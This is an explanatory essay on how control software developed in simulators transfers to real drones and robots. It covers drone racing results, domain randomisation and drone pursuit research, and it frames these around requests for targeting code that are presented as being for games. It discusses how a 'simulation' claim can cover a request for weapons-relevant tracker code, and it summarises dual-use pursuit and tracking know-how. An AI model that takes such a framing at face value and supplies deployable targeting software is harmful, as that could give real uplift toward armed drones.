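# "It is only a simulation": how AI models should treat weapons requests framed as games or simulators

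## Simulators, games and the software that controls machines

AI models now write a lot of software that controls how things move, such as video game enemies, factory robot arms and small drones. Some people ask these models for code to chase, track or pick out a target, and say it is for a game or a simulator. A simulator is a program that computes how a machine and its surroundings would behave, so that engineers can develop or test software before running it on the real machine. Companies that train AI models have to decide how much a user's claim that the code is for a game or simulator should affect the model's response.

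Two versions of one request show why that is hard. In the first, someone building an arcade game asks for a homing missile that curves after an enemy ship and blows it up. In the second, someone asks for a program that picks a moving object out of a camera picture, keeps it in view and sends steering commands to a real autopilot (the software that keeps a drone in the air and on course), and adds that it is for a simulator. Both people may well be telling the truth, and both see much the same thing on the screen, one object following another. But the missile script can do nothing outside its game, while the tracker might steer a real aircraft with few or no changes.

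Should a model judge the second request by the person's stated purpose or by what the code could do outside the simulator? If it judges by the code, how should it treat students and game developers whose requests sound worse than they are? Answering either question usefully requires some idea of what control software consists of and how much of it a game leaves out.

### The parts of a control system

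Control engineers think of their subject as a loop, which Åström and Murray (2006), in *Feedback Systems*, divide into sensing, computation and actuation. One of their first examples is the thermostat, which measures a building's temperature, compares it with the set temperature, and turns the heating on or off. Because heating plants respond late, a good thermostat switches off a little before the room is warm enough. Control code is software that does the computation in such a loop. It turns sensor readings into commands for actuators, which are the motors and other devices that do the physical work. In a modern car, for example, the cruise control code takes in the car's speed and outputs a throttle setting.

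A drone needs the same loop with more steps in the middle. PX4, an open-source autopilot popular with university researchers, is typical. It takes readings from gyroscopes and accelerometers, which measure motion, and from a satellite-navigation receiver and perhaps a camera. Each sensor is noisy and gives only part of the picture, so an estimator combines their readings into a best guess at the vehicle's state, which is its position, speed and orientation. A controller compares that guess with what the drone should be doing and works out a correction, such as a new tilt and a little more thrust. A component called the mixer then translates the correction into a command for each motor, which depends on where the motors sit and how the vehicle's weight is spread. The four blocks of the loop are sensing, state estimation, decision and actuation.

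A program that uses a camera to make a drone follow something must estimate that thing's position as well as the drone's own state. It has to estimate the position from a picture in which the thing may cover a few pixels, pass behind a tree or look just like its neighbours. The program often runs on a companion computer, a second small computer beside the autopilot, and sends requests to move or turn to the autopilot, which flies the drone.

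Engineers can write the decision block by hand or have a computer learn it. In the second case the result is a policy, a learned function, usually a neural network, that maps observations to actions. A policy for a warehouse robot might take in the distances to the nearest shelves and give out wheel speeds. Reinforcement learning is one way to train a policy. The computer tries actions, receives a number called the reward that grades the result, and adjusts the policy so as to collect more of it; a simulated car could gain reward for every metre it stays in its lane and lose some for touching the kerb. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, give the aim in mathematical form. In a slightly simplified notation, the best policy is the one with the highest expected value of

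R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where Rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less. Learning of this kind takes a very large number of tries, many of them bad ones, which is a strong reason to do it where nothing can break.

### How a game skips the hard parts

Unreal Engine, a toolkit for building games, includes most of what a developer needs to make an arcade homing missile. According to Epic Games' *unreal.ProjectileMovementComponent*, the reference page for the part of the engine that moves projectiles, homing is a property that a developer switches on. The developer then sets little more than the target, how strongly the missile accelerates towards it and, optionally, a speed limit.

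The missile never has to find its target, because the game placed the enemy ship and the missile script can read its exact position from memory. That position is part of what engineers call the ground-truth state, the exact positions and speeds that a simulator or game stores and a real machine must estimate. A script that can read the ground-truth state doesn't need sensing or estimation. It doesn't need most of actuation either, because the engine moves the missile to its new position at each tick of the game's clock, without motors or fins. The script only has to make the decision, which is to accelerate towards the target's position. If somebody copied it onto a real vehicle, it would lack the exact positions it needs as input, and its output would not control the vehicle's motors or fins.

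Symbols make the same omission easy to see. Aljalbout and colleagues write z = O(s), where s is the true state of the world, O is the sensor model and z is the resulting observation. On a real drone, O loses much of the state. A camera reduces a street to a grid of coloured dots, and the software has to infer the street from them. In the arcade game, z = s. A simulated sensor can also report the full state without noise, which makes the mathematical problem simpler. A robotics project can therefore look serious and still depend on information that no real machine will have.

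### From arcade game to hardware-in-the-loop

Several kinds of program fall between an arcade missile game and the software that flies a real aircraft. They differ in how much of their content a real machine would also need.

A realistic game adds physics, so its vehicles have weight and momentum and drift in a crosswind. The best examples are the flight simulators that pilots and hobbyists use at home. *Survey of Simulators for Aerial Robots* (Dimmig, Silano and colleagues, 2023) includes several of these among the 44 programs it reviews. One is X-Plane, which combines realistic aircraft dynamics with simulated weather and lighting. Control code that flies well in such a program has handled inertia and gusts, as it would have to outdoors. However, a computer-controlled enemy pilot in a realistic game can still read the player's position from the game's memory, and developers have little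 reason to make it find the player by sight.

Research simulators add simulated sensors and let software take the controls in place of a person with a joystick. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026) describes CARLA, a civil driving simulator that runs on an older version of the engine with the ready-made missile. It draws streets, buildings and vehicles to real-world scale. Researchers have used its images to train software that recognises objects in the street, and its roads to train software that drives a car along a set route. Other research simulators specialise in laser scanners, or run thousands of drones in parallel so that a policy can learn faster. Software that receives an image instead of a list of positions also has to do estimation, which means working out for itself what is around it and where. Simulated sensors give cleaner data than real ones, and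 simulated friction, motors and air are never exactly right. The differences between simulator and world that make software perform worse when it is moved from one to the other are called the reality gap. Using a policy or program developed in simulation on real hardware is called sim-to-real transfer, and robotics has a whole set of methods for it.

In the simulators described so far, the software on board the machine may be a stand-in written only for the simulator. Software-in-the-loop testing uses the real control software. PX4's *Simulation* describes a setup in which the autopilot's flight code runs on an ordinary computer. The simulator sends the code invented readings from motion sensors and a satellite receiver, the code returns motor commands, and the simulator applies them to a modelled vehicle. An operator can command this vehicle through the same ground-station program or radio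 controller as a real one. The ground-truth state is still available, but developers now use it to check the estimator, by logging the true position and measuring how far off the estimate was. ArduPilot's *Simulation* describes much the same arrangement for another widely used open-source autopilot, and gives the reason that crashing a virtual vehicle costs much less than crashing a real one.

The tracker from the second request is an example of software that can control a machine. *aerial-autonomy-stack* (Panerati, Sajjadi and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework from the National Research Council Canada that uses the same source code in simulation and on the aircraft, including the camera software on the companion computer. With software like this, code requested "for a simulator" can be the same code that runs on a drone.

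Hardware-in-the-loop testing includes the machine's own electronics. PX4's *Hardware in the Loop Simulation (HITL)* describes a version in which the normal autopilot software runs on the real flight controller, the circuit board that would sit inside the drone, while a simulator on a nearby computer sends it sensor readings through a cable. The motors stay off. According to ArduPilot's *HITL Simulators*, a page now in the project's archive, engineers configure the autopilot exactly as they would for flight, then connect it to a computer instead of the aircraft. Code that worked on a large desktop machine must now run on a small processor that has little memory and tends to overheat. Panerati and colleagues extend the method to the companion computer and the radio links between drones, which leaves out only the airframe, the real sensors, the motors and the weather.

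This order is only rough. According to PX4, software-in-the-loop testing runs more of the standard autopilot code than hardware-in-the-loop testing does, because some modules skip part of their normal work when the real board is in simulation mode. Games can also be connected to real autopilot software. For example, a hobbyist can buy RealFlight, a commercial flight simulator, on the games shop Steam and follow ArduPilot's *Using SITL with RealFlight* to have it supply the physics while the autopilot software flies the model. ArduPilot's *Using SITL with PteroSim* describes a similar setup with a simulator that runs on Unreal Engine 5. The labels "game" and "simulator" are therefore poor guides to what a piece of code can do. It is more useful to ask where the code gets its readings and where it sends its commands.

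### Who makes these requests

Game developers ask for the arcade version, and homing projectiles are so common in games that a general-purpose engine includes them as a setting. Students ask because they learn on simulators. RotorPy, one of the programs that Dimmig and colleagues review, began as a teaching tool for a robotics course at the University of Pennsylvania. The Dronecode Foundation, the body behind PX4, ran its *PX4 Simulator Community Survey* (2025) to find out what people needed from drone simulators, and invited answers from beginners, researchers working on autonomous flight and engineers building commercial systems.

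Defence firms and government laboratories use the same tools. Dronecode's *PX4 Developer Summit 2026 Recap* (2026) describes talks by university groups and software companies, a light show over Minneapolis with a few hundred drones, and a speech in which PX4's creator, Lorenz Meier, described serious and growing government interest in using the autopilot for defence. Canada's defence research agency paid for part of the framework that Panerati and colleagues built. An autopilot that can serve both a light show and an army is dual-use, meaning it has both civil and military, or both harmless and harmful, applications.

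People who want a weapon can describe their project in the same words as a student. Those words may even be true for the moment, since anyone who plans to fly a drone has good reason to simulate it first. A simulation claim is a statement to a model that a request, or a scene the model has to interpret, belongs only to a simulator or game. How much one can learn from such a claim about the person making it is an empirical question.

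Uplift is how much a model's help raises a person's chance of causing harm, compared with having no such help. Instructions for opening a jammed bicycle lock give a thief very little uplift if every repair manual contains them. The arcade missile gives practically none, because it works only in the game. The uplift from the tracker depends on the person. Without help, an experienced robotics engineer could assemble one from open-source parts, but a beginner might get stuck at the first step.

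A model refuses when it declines to do all or part of what somebody asks, such as forging a doctor's note. Refusing harmless requests is usually called over-refusal, as when a model will not explain how to "kill" a frozen program on a laptop. Companies may also put a classifier around the main model. This is a separate model that screens requests or answers and can block them, much as a spam filter does with email. A crude classifier that reacted to the word "missile" would block the arcade developer and let the tracker through.

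## How control software trained in simulation comes to work on hardware

Code that reads real sensors and commands real motors can still crash a drone. The simulator may have had smoother air than the test field, or motors that responded slightly too quickly, and these small errors add up within seconds. How useful "simulator" code is outside a simulator therefore depends on how much the simulator differs from reality and how much work it takes to overcome those differences. Drone racing provides some of the best measurements of both, because flights are timed and crashes are obvious.

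### Where simulators go wrong

Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap, which is a difference between two environments, from the performance gap, which is the effect of that difference on a particular policy. They define the performance gap as

G(π) = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

Here π is the policy, J_sim(π) is the average total reward it earns in the simulator, with later rewards counting for less, and J_real(π) is the same average on the real machine. No simulator reproduces the world exactly. To transfer well, a policy needs a small G, which it can have even in a flawed simulator if it works about equally well with and without the flaws.

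Many of the flaws concern dynamics, meaning how the machine moves when forces act on it. Simulators usually treat a drone's frame as perfectly rigid, although real frames bend and vibrate. They simplify turbulence, which is chaotic. They rarely model the battery, whose voltage drops under heavy load, so a policy that calls for full thrust may get less than it got in training. A simulator with the right equations can also have the wrong values for mass or drag, and measurements become outdated as parts wear.

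Actuators cause a second group of errors. In most simulators, a motor delivers exactly the commanded force immediately. A real motor needs time to change speed, and the electronics that drive it may ignore very small commands or cap very large ones. Manufacturers often restrict access to the software in these parts, so an engineer may not know how it filters commands.

Delay also builds up in the rest of the system. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) points out that most simulators assume an action takes effect the moment the policy chooses it. On a real drone, the camera first has to take a picture and the computer has to process it. At 20 metres per second, a drone covers 80 centimetres during a 40-millisecond delay, more than half the width of a typical racing gate.

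Simulated sensors also differ from real ones. Many simulated cameras lack lens flare and rolling shutter, which skews fast-moving objects because a cheap camera reads a picture row by row. Simulators tend to add random noise of constant strength to sensor readings, whereas real noise changes with light, temperature and the drone's motion.

Reinforcement learning makes all of these errors more serious because it keeps whatever behaviour earns reward, including behaviour that works only because of a mistake in the simulator. If a simulator left out the disturbed air near the ground, for instance, training might produce a racing policy that flies the drone just above the floor, and the real drone might hit it.

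### A hovering drone of uncertain mass

Engineers have several ways to deal with the gap, and a drone that only has to hover is enough to show how they differ. Suppose the simulated drone has a mass of 1 kilogram, but the real one carries a bigger battery and has a mass of 1.2. With gravity rounded to 10 metres per second squared, hovering takes 10 newtons of thrust in the simulator and 12 in reality. Suppose also that the policy is a simple rule:

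thrust = 10 + k × e

where e is how far the drone is below its target height, in metres, and k is the strength of the correction, in newtons per metre. (A real rule would also need damping, so that the drone doesn't bob up and down.) The real drone settles where thrust equals weight, so 10 + ke = 12 and e = 2/k. If k is 2, the drone hovers a full metre too low.

System identification means measuring the real machine and putting the results into the simulator. In this case a kitchen scale is enough. After the engineer changes the simulated mass to 1.2 kilograms and trains again, the rule starts from 12 newtons and the height error disappears. Most properties of a drone are harder to measure, so engineers estimate them from flight logs. They fly the drone by hand, record what the motors did and how the drone moved, and look for the simulator parameters that best reproduce that motion from the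 motor data. If the simulator's equations are wrong, no choice of parameters will fix them, but engineers can train a residual model, a learned correction they add to the simulator's output.

Domain randomisation takes the opposite approach and deliberately leaves the parameters uncertain. The computer practises on many slightly different simulated machines and looks for the policy with the best average result:

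π* = arg max_π E_{ξ∼p} [ J_ξ(π) ]

The symbol ξ is a set of simulator parameters, such as mass, drag and motor delay, and p is the probability distribution from which the computer draws a new set for each practice run. J_ξ(π) is the average total reward of policy π in a simulator with parameters ξ. E_{ξ∼p} is the average over all the draws, and "arg max" means that π* is the policy with the highest such average.

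Suppose the hovering drone's mass is 0.8, 1.0 or 1.2 kilograms with equal probability, and we compare a gentle rule (k = 2) with a stiff one (k = 8). The score for each hover is minus the square of the height error, minus a penalty for jerky motor commands. The penalty is 0.05 for the gentle rule and 0.20 for the stiff one.

| Rule | 0.8 kg | 1.0 kg | 1.2 kg | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle (k = 2) | −1.05 | −0.05 | −1.05 | −0.72 |
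| Stiff (k = 8) | −0.26 | −0.20 | −0.26 | −0.24 |

Training on the 1-kilogram drone alone would favour the gentle rule, but training on all three masses favours the stiff rule, which is never more than 25 centimetres off. If the real drone turns out to weigh 1 kilogram, the stiff rule will score worse than the gentle rule would have.

In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) measured the same trade-off on two real racing drones, one with 3-inch propellers and one with 5-inch propellers. They estimated each drone's parameters from manual flights, then trained policies with each parameter varying by up to 0, 10, 20 or 30 per cent around its estimate. They also trained one general policy over ranges wide enough to include both drones. The course was a figure of eight with seven gates. The table gives the number of gates each policy passed in 12 seconds, over three flights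 and three matching simulator runs.

| Randomisation in training | 3-inch, simulator | 3-inch, flight | 5-inch, simulator | 5-inch, flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 5–7 | 59–60 | 8–13 |
| 10% | 46 | 38–39 | 58 | 46–47 |
| 20% | 43 | 35–36 | 58 | 48–49 |
| 30% | 41 | 37 | 48 | 41–42 |
| General policy | 42 | 31 | 53 | 46 |

The policies trained without randomisation did as well as any in the simulator but failed within seconds in the air, even though the team had measured both drones. Randomising by 10 per cent recovered most of the performance, and randomising more mostly made the drones slower. In simulation, a policy trained for one drone crashed in almost every run on the other, even with 30 per cent randomisation, because the two sets of parameters didn't overlap. The general policy worked on both, with some loss of speed on the smaller one.

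Online adaptation makes part of the correction during the flight. The hovering drone's software could slowly raise its base thrust for as long as the drone stays below the target, going from 10 newtons to 12 whatever the cause of the shortfall. Learned controllers can do something similar by inferring the vehicle's properties from its last few movements, or by updating part of a neural network during the flight. *SkyJEPA* (Rao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns that updating the network takes extra computing power, constant data collection, and safeguards against a half-adapted model making the drone unstable. Ferede and colleagues gave their network a record of recent states and actions, which might have let it adapt, but found no clear improvement.

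The last method is to have the policy output commands that a real flight controller already accepts and can carry out while correcting errors by itself. If the command is "hold this height", the autopilot's feedback loop supplies the missing 2 newtons, so the policy doesn't have to account for the drone's mass. Racing needs faster reactions, so many racing policies output total thrust and the rotation rate about each axis, the same commands a human racing pilot gives with the sticks. An ordinary flight controller turns these into motor signals. The simulator has to model more of the vehicle's physics correctly when a policy's commands are closer to the motors.

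In practice, teams combine these methods. Aljalbout and colleagues' general recipe ends with testing on the real machine, then correcting the simulator and training again.

### Swift's victories in 2022

Swift, a system from the University of Zurich and its partners, was the first autonomous drone to race at the level of human world champions. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes its two parts. The perception part estimated the drone's position using motion sensors and a camera, finding the corners of the racing gates in the image and comparing them with a map of the track. The control part was a small neural network that turned this estimate into thrust and rotation commands. The network's basic training ran on 100 simulated drones in parallel and took 50 minutes on a single workstation.

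The team then improved the simulator with real data. They flew the first version of the policy round the real track while a motion-capture system, a set of fixed cameras around the room, recorded the drone's exact position. From three flights, about 50 seconds in all, the team measured how far the drone's own position estimates drifted and how its real accelerations differed from the simulated ones. They added both kinds of error to the simulator and trained the policy further there. All the training took place in simulation, but the second round depended on data from flights with that drone on that track.

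Kaufmann and colleagues also used real data beyond the 50 seconds. They had already used motion-capture flights on the race track to fit their model of the air's effect on the drone, and logs from the flight controller to fit their models of the battery and the controller. The controller model predicted individual motor commands to within 1 per cent. Someone who copied the method with a different drone would have to repeat most of these measurements.

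In 2022 Swift raced against Alex Vanover, Thomas Bitmatta and Marvin Schaepper, who had all won national or international titles. The pilots had a week to practise on the track. Swift won 15 of 25 races: five of nine against Vanover, four of seven against Bitmatta and six of nine against Schaepper. It also set the fastest time, beating the best human time by half a second. It lost four races because it hit its opponent, four because it hit a gate and only two because it was slower.

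Kaufmann and colleagues also tested how other methods would do without real data. They ran controllers designed for an idealised drone in simulations with realistic aerodynamics, noisy position estimates or both. A policy with no preparation for these conditions, a policy trained with domain randomisation and a conventional controller that followed a precomputed path all failed to complete a lap. The team acknowledged that the comparison favoured Swift, because only Swift had learned from real flights. When given the same data on position errors, the other methods got further round the track but still didn't complete it reliably. On this evidence, domain randomisation seems a poor substitute for real flight data at racing speed.

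### Abu Dhabi, April 2025

In 2025 a team from Delft University of Technology beat human champions in a drone race in Abu Dhabi, using a method that relied heavily on domain randomisation. The race was also harder to prepare for than the Zurich researchers' had been. According to TU Delft's announcement, the Zurich researchers had controlled their own hardware and track, whereas the Abu Dhabi organisers supplied the drones and designed the course. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) adds that the teams could not measure the track precisely and had no motion capture at any stage. Each drone had one forward-facing camera and a motion sensor.

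The Delft system used one neural network to find gates in the picture and conventional geometry to calculate a position from their corners. A second, very small network then sent commands straight to the four motors, 500 times a second. This removed the ordinary flight controller's correction loop, so this network had to compensate for differences between the simulated and real motors. The team trained it in a fairly simple simulator, varying most parameters by 40 per cent or more, then put it on the drone with no further training, which is called zero-shot transfer. On the fastest lap, the measured forces and motor speeds sometimes differed from the simulator's standard values by more than 30 per cent, but the drone stayed stable.

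On 11 and 12 April 2025 the drone won the time trial for autonomous systems and then a knockout tournament against three former world champions. Its best time for two laps was 16.56 seconds, and it reached about 100 kilometres per hour. The tournament is weaker evidence of relative speed than the headline suggests, because none of the three pilots has a finishing time from a heat against the drone, and the drone has none from the final. But Yuki, the other finalist, took 20.74 seconds in the semi-final. Other autonomous entries were much slower. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes a system that finished on the podium in several categories at the championship, with a top speed of 43.2 kilometres per hour in the time trial.

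Bahnam and colleagues also compared simulated and real results for the policies they trained during the competition. The simulator predicted completion times well but crashes poorly. All the policies finished about 90 per cent of their simulated runs, but the policy that won the time trial finished only five of its seven real flights, while a much slower one finished 38 of 43. The simulator did not realistically model errors in the camera-based position estimate, and the team blames such errors for some of the crashes.

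Some failures came from the hardware. In hard turns the drone shook so much that the accelerometer reached the end of its range and gave wildly wrong readings, which caused both of the winning policy's crashes. The team then substituted a calculated acceleration whenever the sensor reached its limit, and the next three flights succeeded. Camera cables that bent under acceleration also picked up interference, which corrupted between 8 and 75 per cent of the images over ten flights. The drone once finished the course with half of its images corrupted, but crashed when three quarters were.

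Later work extended zero-shot transfer to outdoor flight. Rao and colleagues trained a network to predict a drone's motion, and a separate optimiser used the predictions to choose commands. The training data came from 20,000 simulated flights of ten seconds each, about 55 hours in total, on 500 variants of the drone whose mass differed from the standard value by up to half. Without retraining the network, the team then flew a real 1.3-kilogram drone outdoors with an added payload and with different propellers. If a controller tolerates such changes, engineers can measure each drone less precisely. The drone found its position by satellite navigation, so the tests covered control but not vision.

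### Collisions that the simulator missed

*Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio, 2025) gives an example of the gap in safety between simulation and hardware. It compares two policies trained to race 32-gram drones. One learned alone and was rewarded for steady progress towards the next gate. The other learned against an opponent and earned most of its reward for being first through gates and first to finish a lap. Neither policy collided in the simulated transfer tests, but both collided in real races, the second much less often.

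Both policies also flew more slowly in reality than in simulation, by 0.76 metres per second for the policy trained alone and 0.43 for the one trained through competition. Both used the same simulator, randomisation and drones, so the design of the reward alone can change how well a policy transfers. The sample was small, with three races of three laps for each comparison on a track.

Opponents proved hard to simulate. A third policy transferred badly to hardware and flew erratically. The competition-trained drone raced it three times and crashed every time, twice while holding a clear lead. Training against simulated opponents had not prepared it for an opponent like this. This matters for any task that involves another vehicle, because careful measurements of one's own drone don't help predict what the other vehicle will do.

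At walking pace the errors are smaller. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues, October 2026) describes a policy trained to fly around pillars with a horizontal speed limit of 1 metre per second. In the hardest real test, the drone reached all 12 target points in a row, flying around and between four pillars with gaps as narrow as 1.01 metres. It stayed clear of the pillars on 11 of the 12 legs, but on the other it came up to 8 centimetres inside the space a pillar was supposed to occupy. The team measured clearance from the drone's centre, so the drone would have hit a solid pillar of that size, but the pillars in the room were only stand-ins for the exact cylinders in the policy's input.

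Part of this error appeared in simulation, before any real flight. When Tan and colleagues moved the policy from their training simulator to a more detailed one that ran the PX4 autopilot, the average deepest intrusion rose from 0.1 to 18.8 millimetres, and the worst was 97.1 millimetres. They suggest training with slightly oversized obstacles to leave a margin. This is sensible when the size of the error is known, but measuring it took 100 runs in the second simulator and then real flights.

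### When realism slows learning

Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues, who work on Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo, argued in *Too Much of a Good Thing* (June 2026) that making simulators more accurate to prevent failures can backfire. Their first complaint is that it ties a team to one simulator. Matching a simulator to a robot takes long tuning of friction, delay, inertia and other values, and the results may not carry over to another simulator because the two programs calculate physics differently. Once a team has a well-matched simulator, switching is hard, so the team's research is limited to what that simulator does well.

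Their second complaint is that heavy robots learn slowly in a realistic simulator. Early in training, a policy tries more or less random movements. A light robot jitters on its feet and soon learns to stand and step. A heavy robot needs much stiffer joints to hold itself up, and the required stiffness grows faster with size than the strength of the motors. According to their scaling argument, a robot twice as large in every direction needs 16 times the stiffness but has only 8 times the torque. Its random movements therefore keep running into the motors' limits. Softer joints would speed up learning, but the resulting policy would transfer badly to hardware.

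They propose first training a policy in a simplified simulator without friction, delay or torque limits, then training a second policy to reproduce the same movements in the accurate simulator. Only the second policy goes onto the robot. They report that the method worked on Apollo, but one case study without measured comparisons can't show how much time it saves or whether it would help small drones, which have no legs to stiffen. The proposal changes when realism is introduced, but still requires the accurate simulator and all the measurement that goes into it.

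### Control transfers better than vision

Motion capture supplied position data in the tests by the teams of Ferede, Pasumarti and Tan, and Tan's policy also received the location and radius of every obstacle in advance. The phrase "zero-shot transfer" tends to obscure this help. These experiments show that a policy can control a real drone when something else supplies the positions it needs. They leave out most of the sensing part of the reality gap, much like the arcade missile that reads its target's position from memory.

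Low-level control now transfers well from simulation to hardware if someone has measured the vehicle. The physics of a small drone in open air is fairly simple and the same everywhere, and one or two dozen parameters describe most of it. Randomisation can cover the remaining errors with a modest loss of speed, as the gate counts show. Even a policy that commands the motors directly has won a championship this way.

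Perception in varied scenes is much harder, because a couple of dozen numbers can't describe every place a camera might look. One remedy is to randomise the simulated images. *Deep Drone Racing* (2019) reports an early success, in which a network trained on simulated gates with random lighting, backgrounds and viewpoints guided a real drone about as well as one trained on real images. Da and colleagues caution that randomising too many visual features at once can make training unstable, and describe methods that raise the difficulty in steps as the policy improves.

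Racing also makes vision unusually easy, because the drone has to recognise only one kind of object, and the team knows its exact shape and approximate location in advance. Even so, Bahnam and colleagues trained their gate detector on 500 hand-labelled real images along with 3,500 artificial ones. The detector depends on the gates being rectangular, and they note that human pilots adapt to other shapes without any training. The system also could not detect other drones, and in the race between four autonomous drones it flew into one of them and came third. Swift's perception could also fail if the lighting or the look of the track differed from training.

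The tracker described earlier, which follows a moving object through a camera, combines both kinds of software. The part that turns "the object is up and to the left" into flight commands would probably transfer with little trouble, especially through a standard autopilot. The part that finds and tracks the object in the picture is more likely to fail outdoors if it has only worked on rendered scenes. A developer can avoid much of that problem by using a detector already trained on real photographs, so the whole program may still work outside the simulator.

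### Work that remains for each vehicle

Adapting control software from simulation to a real drone can take very little flight time. Swift's final correction took 50 seconds of flying, and Ferede and colleagues got their parameters from manual flights and a standard statistical fit. But both methods require already having a working drone with reliable logs, and Swift's also requires a room full of motion-capture cameras.

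The preparation also includes mechanical work that no simulator can do. Before their policies could fly fast, Ferede and colleagues had to stop propeller vibration from overwhelming the accelerometer. They compared several damping materials and mounted the flight controller between layers of gel pads. In Abu Dhabi, a crash or repair could shift the camera on its flexible mount by a degree or two, enough to spoil the position estimate. After each crash or repair, the team flew the course with a cautious policy and used an optimisation program to calculate the new camera angle from the recorded images. They also retrained their policies during the competition to find an acceptable balance between speed and crashes.

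Changing the vehicle can undo much of this. New propellers or a heavier payload may fall within the range that a policy was trained on, as in the outdoor flights of Rao and colleagues. A different airframe may not, and then the engineer has to measure it and retrain the policy, although most of the code stays the same. A simulator-trained policy is therefore most useful to someone who owns the drone it was made for, or who can measure another one and interpret a crash log. It may be of little use to a beginner with a different drone unless they have help with those tasks.

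## Robotics research with both civil and military uses

Universities did most of the research on racing drones, and anyone can read it. Some university teams also train drones to chase each other, and they publish those results openly too. Armed forces pay for research on a very similar problem, and in the United States that research has moved from simulated dogfights in 2020 to AI software that flies real fighter jets. A request for pursuit code could come from either civil or military research, so it is useful to know what turns robotics work into weapons work.

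### Five ways to draw the line

One could look at the method, the task, the payload, the user or the declared purpose.

Civil and military robotics rarely use separate methods. In *Generalizable Domain Adaptation for Sim-and-Real Policy Co-Training*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) taught a robot arm to hang up mugs and put coffee pods in a drawer, using 1,000 simulated demonstrations of each task and at most 25 real ones. Their technique teaches the policy to treat matching simulated and real camera data alike, and it is not specific to these tasks. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) call many robotics algorithms inherently dual-use. In their view, methods from self-driving cars and computer vision already provide most of what is needed for an armed vehicle that can move around and find enemy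 soldiers. Tran (2026) makes the same point in *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models* about world models, which learn from video and other data to predict what will happen next in a scene. A rule against methods with military uses would therefore exclude most of robotics.

The task is a better guide to a project's purpose. Choosing when to set off an explosive and deciding which person in a crowd to attack have no obvious civil use. Pursuit does, because a drone that follows a moving object can film a cyclist or keep a lost walker in view until help arrives. *Online Planning for Multi-UAV Pursuit-Evasion in Unknown Environments Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2024) lists drone defence, combat between drones, and search and rescue as applications of the research. A pursuit task is a reason to look more closely at a project, but it doesn't show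 whether the project is civil or military.

A robotics project that includes a warhead is weapons work. The lack of a warhead is much weaker evidence that a project is civil, since somebody can add a payload later, and a fast drone can injure people by hitting them. Military researchers also do a lot of their work without live weapons. For example, the first American fighter jet that AI software flew in mock combat had only simulated weapons.

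Who funds or uses robotics research can be a misleading guide to whether its applications are civil or military. China's national science foundation, a civil body, helped pay for both of the pursuit studies described below. Canada's defence research agency helped pay for a drone framework that any student can use. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that Bill Gray, chief test pilot at the US Air Force Test Pilot School, said every lesson from the school's AI dogfights applies to any task one could give an autonomous system.

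Another weakness of a declared purpose is that it can be honest and still not restrict anyone. David Danks, a professor of data science and philosophy, once helped develop an algorithm for studying the structure of the human brain. In *The Military's Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence*, published in the magazine Undark, he said intelligence agencies were probably using it, because messages within the brain resemble those between the members of a terrorist cell. "That isn't what we designed it for at all," he said.

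Combining criteria works better than relying on one. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues propose extra oversight for military AI systems that meet two conditions. The system must depend on machine learning that brings risks such as misidentifying targets, and that machine learning must contribute to decisions about lethal force, even if only by advising a human. They want oversight to start from how a system behaves, because labels such as "fully autonomous" and statements of intent are poor guides to its behavior.

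This test requires extra oversight for a camera tracker in a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it, but not for the same tracker following cyclists for a film crew. But the test only covers systems that are already military, so one has to apply the user criterion before considering behaviour. It also suits finished systems better than code that has only been requested, because one has to estimate what that code would do once it was running on a machine.

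### Drones that chase drones in the laboratory

Pursuit has long been an academic subject. Rufus Isaacs published the standard mathematical treatment in 1965, in a book whose subtitle mentions both warfare and pursuit. Policies trained in simulation can now steer real drones in a pursuit.

Chen and colleagues' system, OPEN, was an early example. Three small quadrotors (drones with four propellers) had to catch an evader 30 per cent faster than they were, in a cylindrical arena less than two metres across with four or five pillars. A drone could detect the evader only when no pillar blocked the line of sight, but it could then signal the others. The evader counted as caught when a drone came within 30 centimetres of it. It moved at constant speed, and a fixed formula, not a learned policy, steered it away from drones, pillars and walls.

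The team supplemented ordinary reinforcement learning with a network that predicted where the evader would go next, so that the drones could cut it off. They also added a program that kept generating new arenas, concentrating on those in which the drones succeeded between half and nine tenths of the time. In simulation the drones caught the evader in 98.7 per cent of runs in one test layout and in every run in the other three. The best competing method in each layout succeeded in between 78 and 92 per cent of runs. The drones also showed some teamwork. In a layout with three escape routes they split up and blocked all three, whereas drones using the conventional methods simply flew towards the evader.

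The flight tests were more modest than the title suggests, because the three real quadrotors chased an evader that existed only in software. A motion-capture system supplied the drones' positions, and a computer beside the arena ran the policy and sent commands by radio. Chen and colleagues flew each layout five times. An early version of the policy that did well in simulation failed in all four layouts on hardware, because its aggressive flying destabilised the drones and made them crash. After further training that rewarded smoother commands, the drones caught the virtual evader in all four layouts. The average number of control steps they needed ranged from 8 per cent fewer to 24 per cent more than the early version had needed in simulation.

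*AgilePE* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removed two of these simplifications by using two real drones, both with learned policies. The pursuer was rewarded for keeping the evader close and inside an imaginary cone extending from the pursuer's front, like the view of a forward camera. The evader was rewarded for leaving the cone and keeping its distance. Each drone ran its own policy on board.

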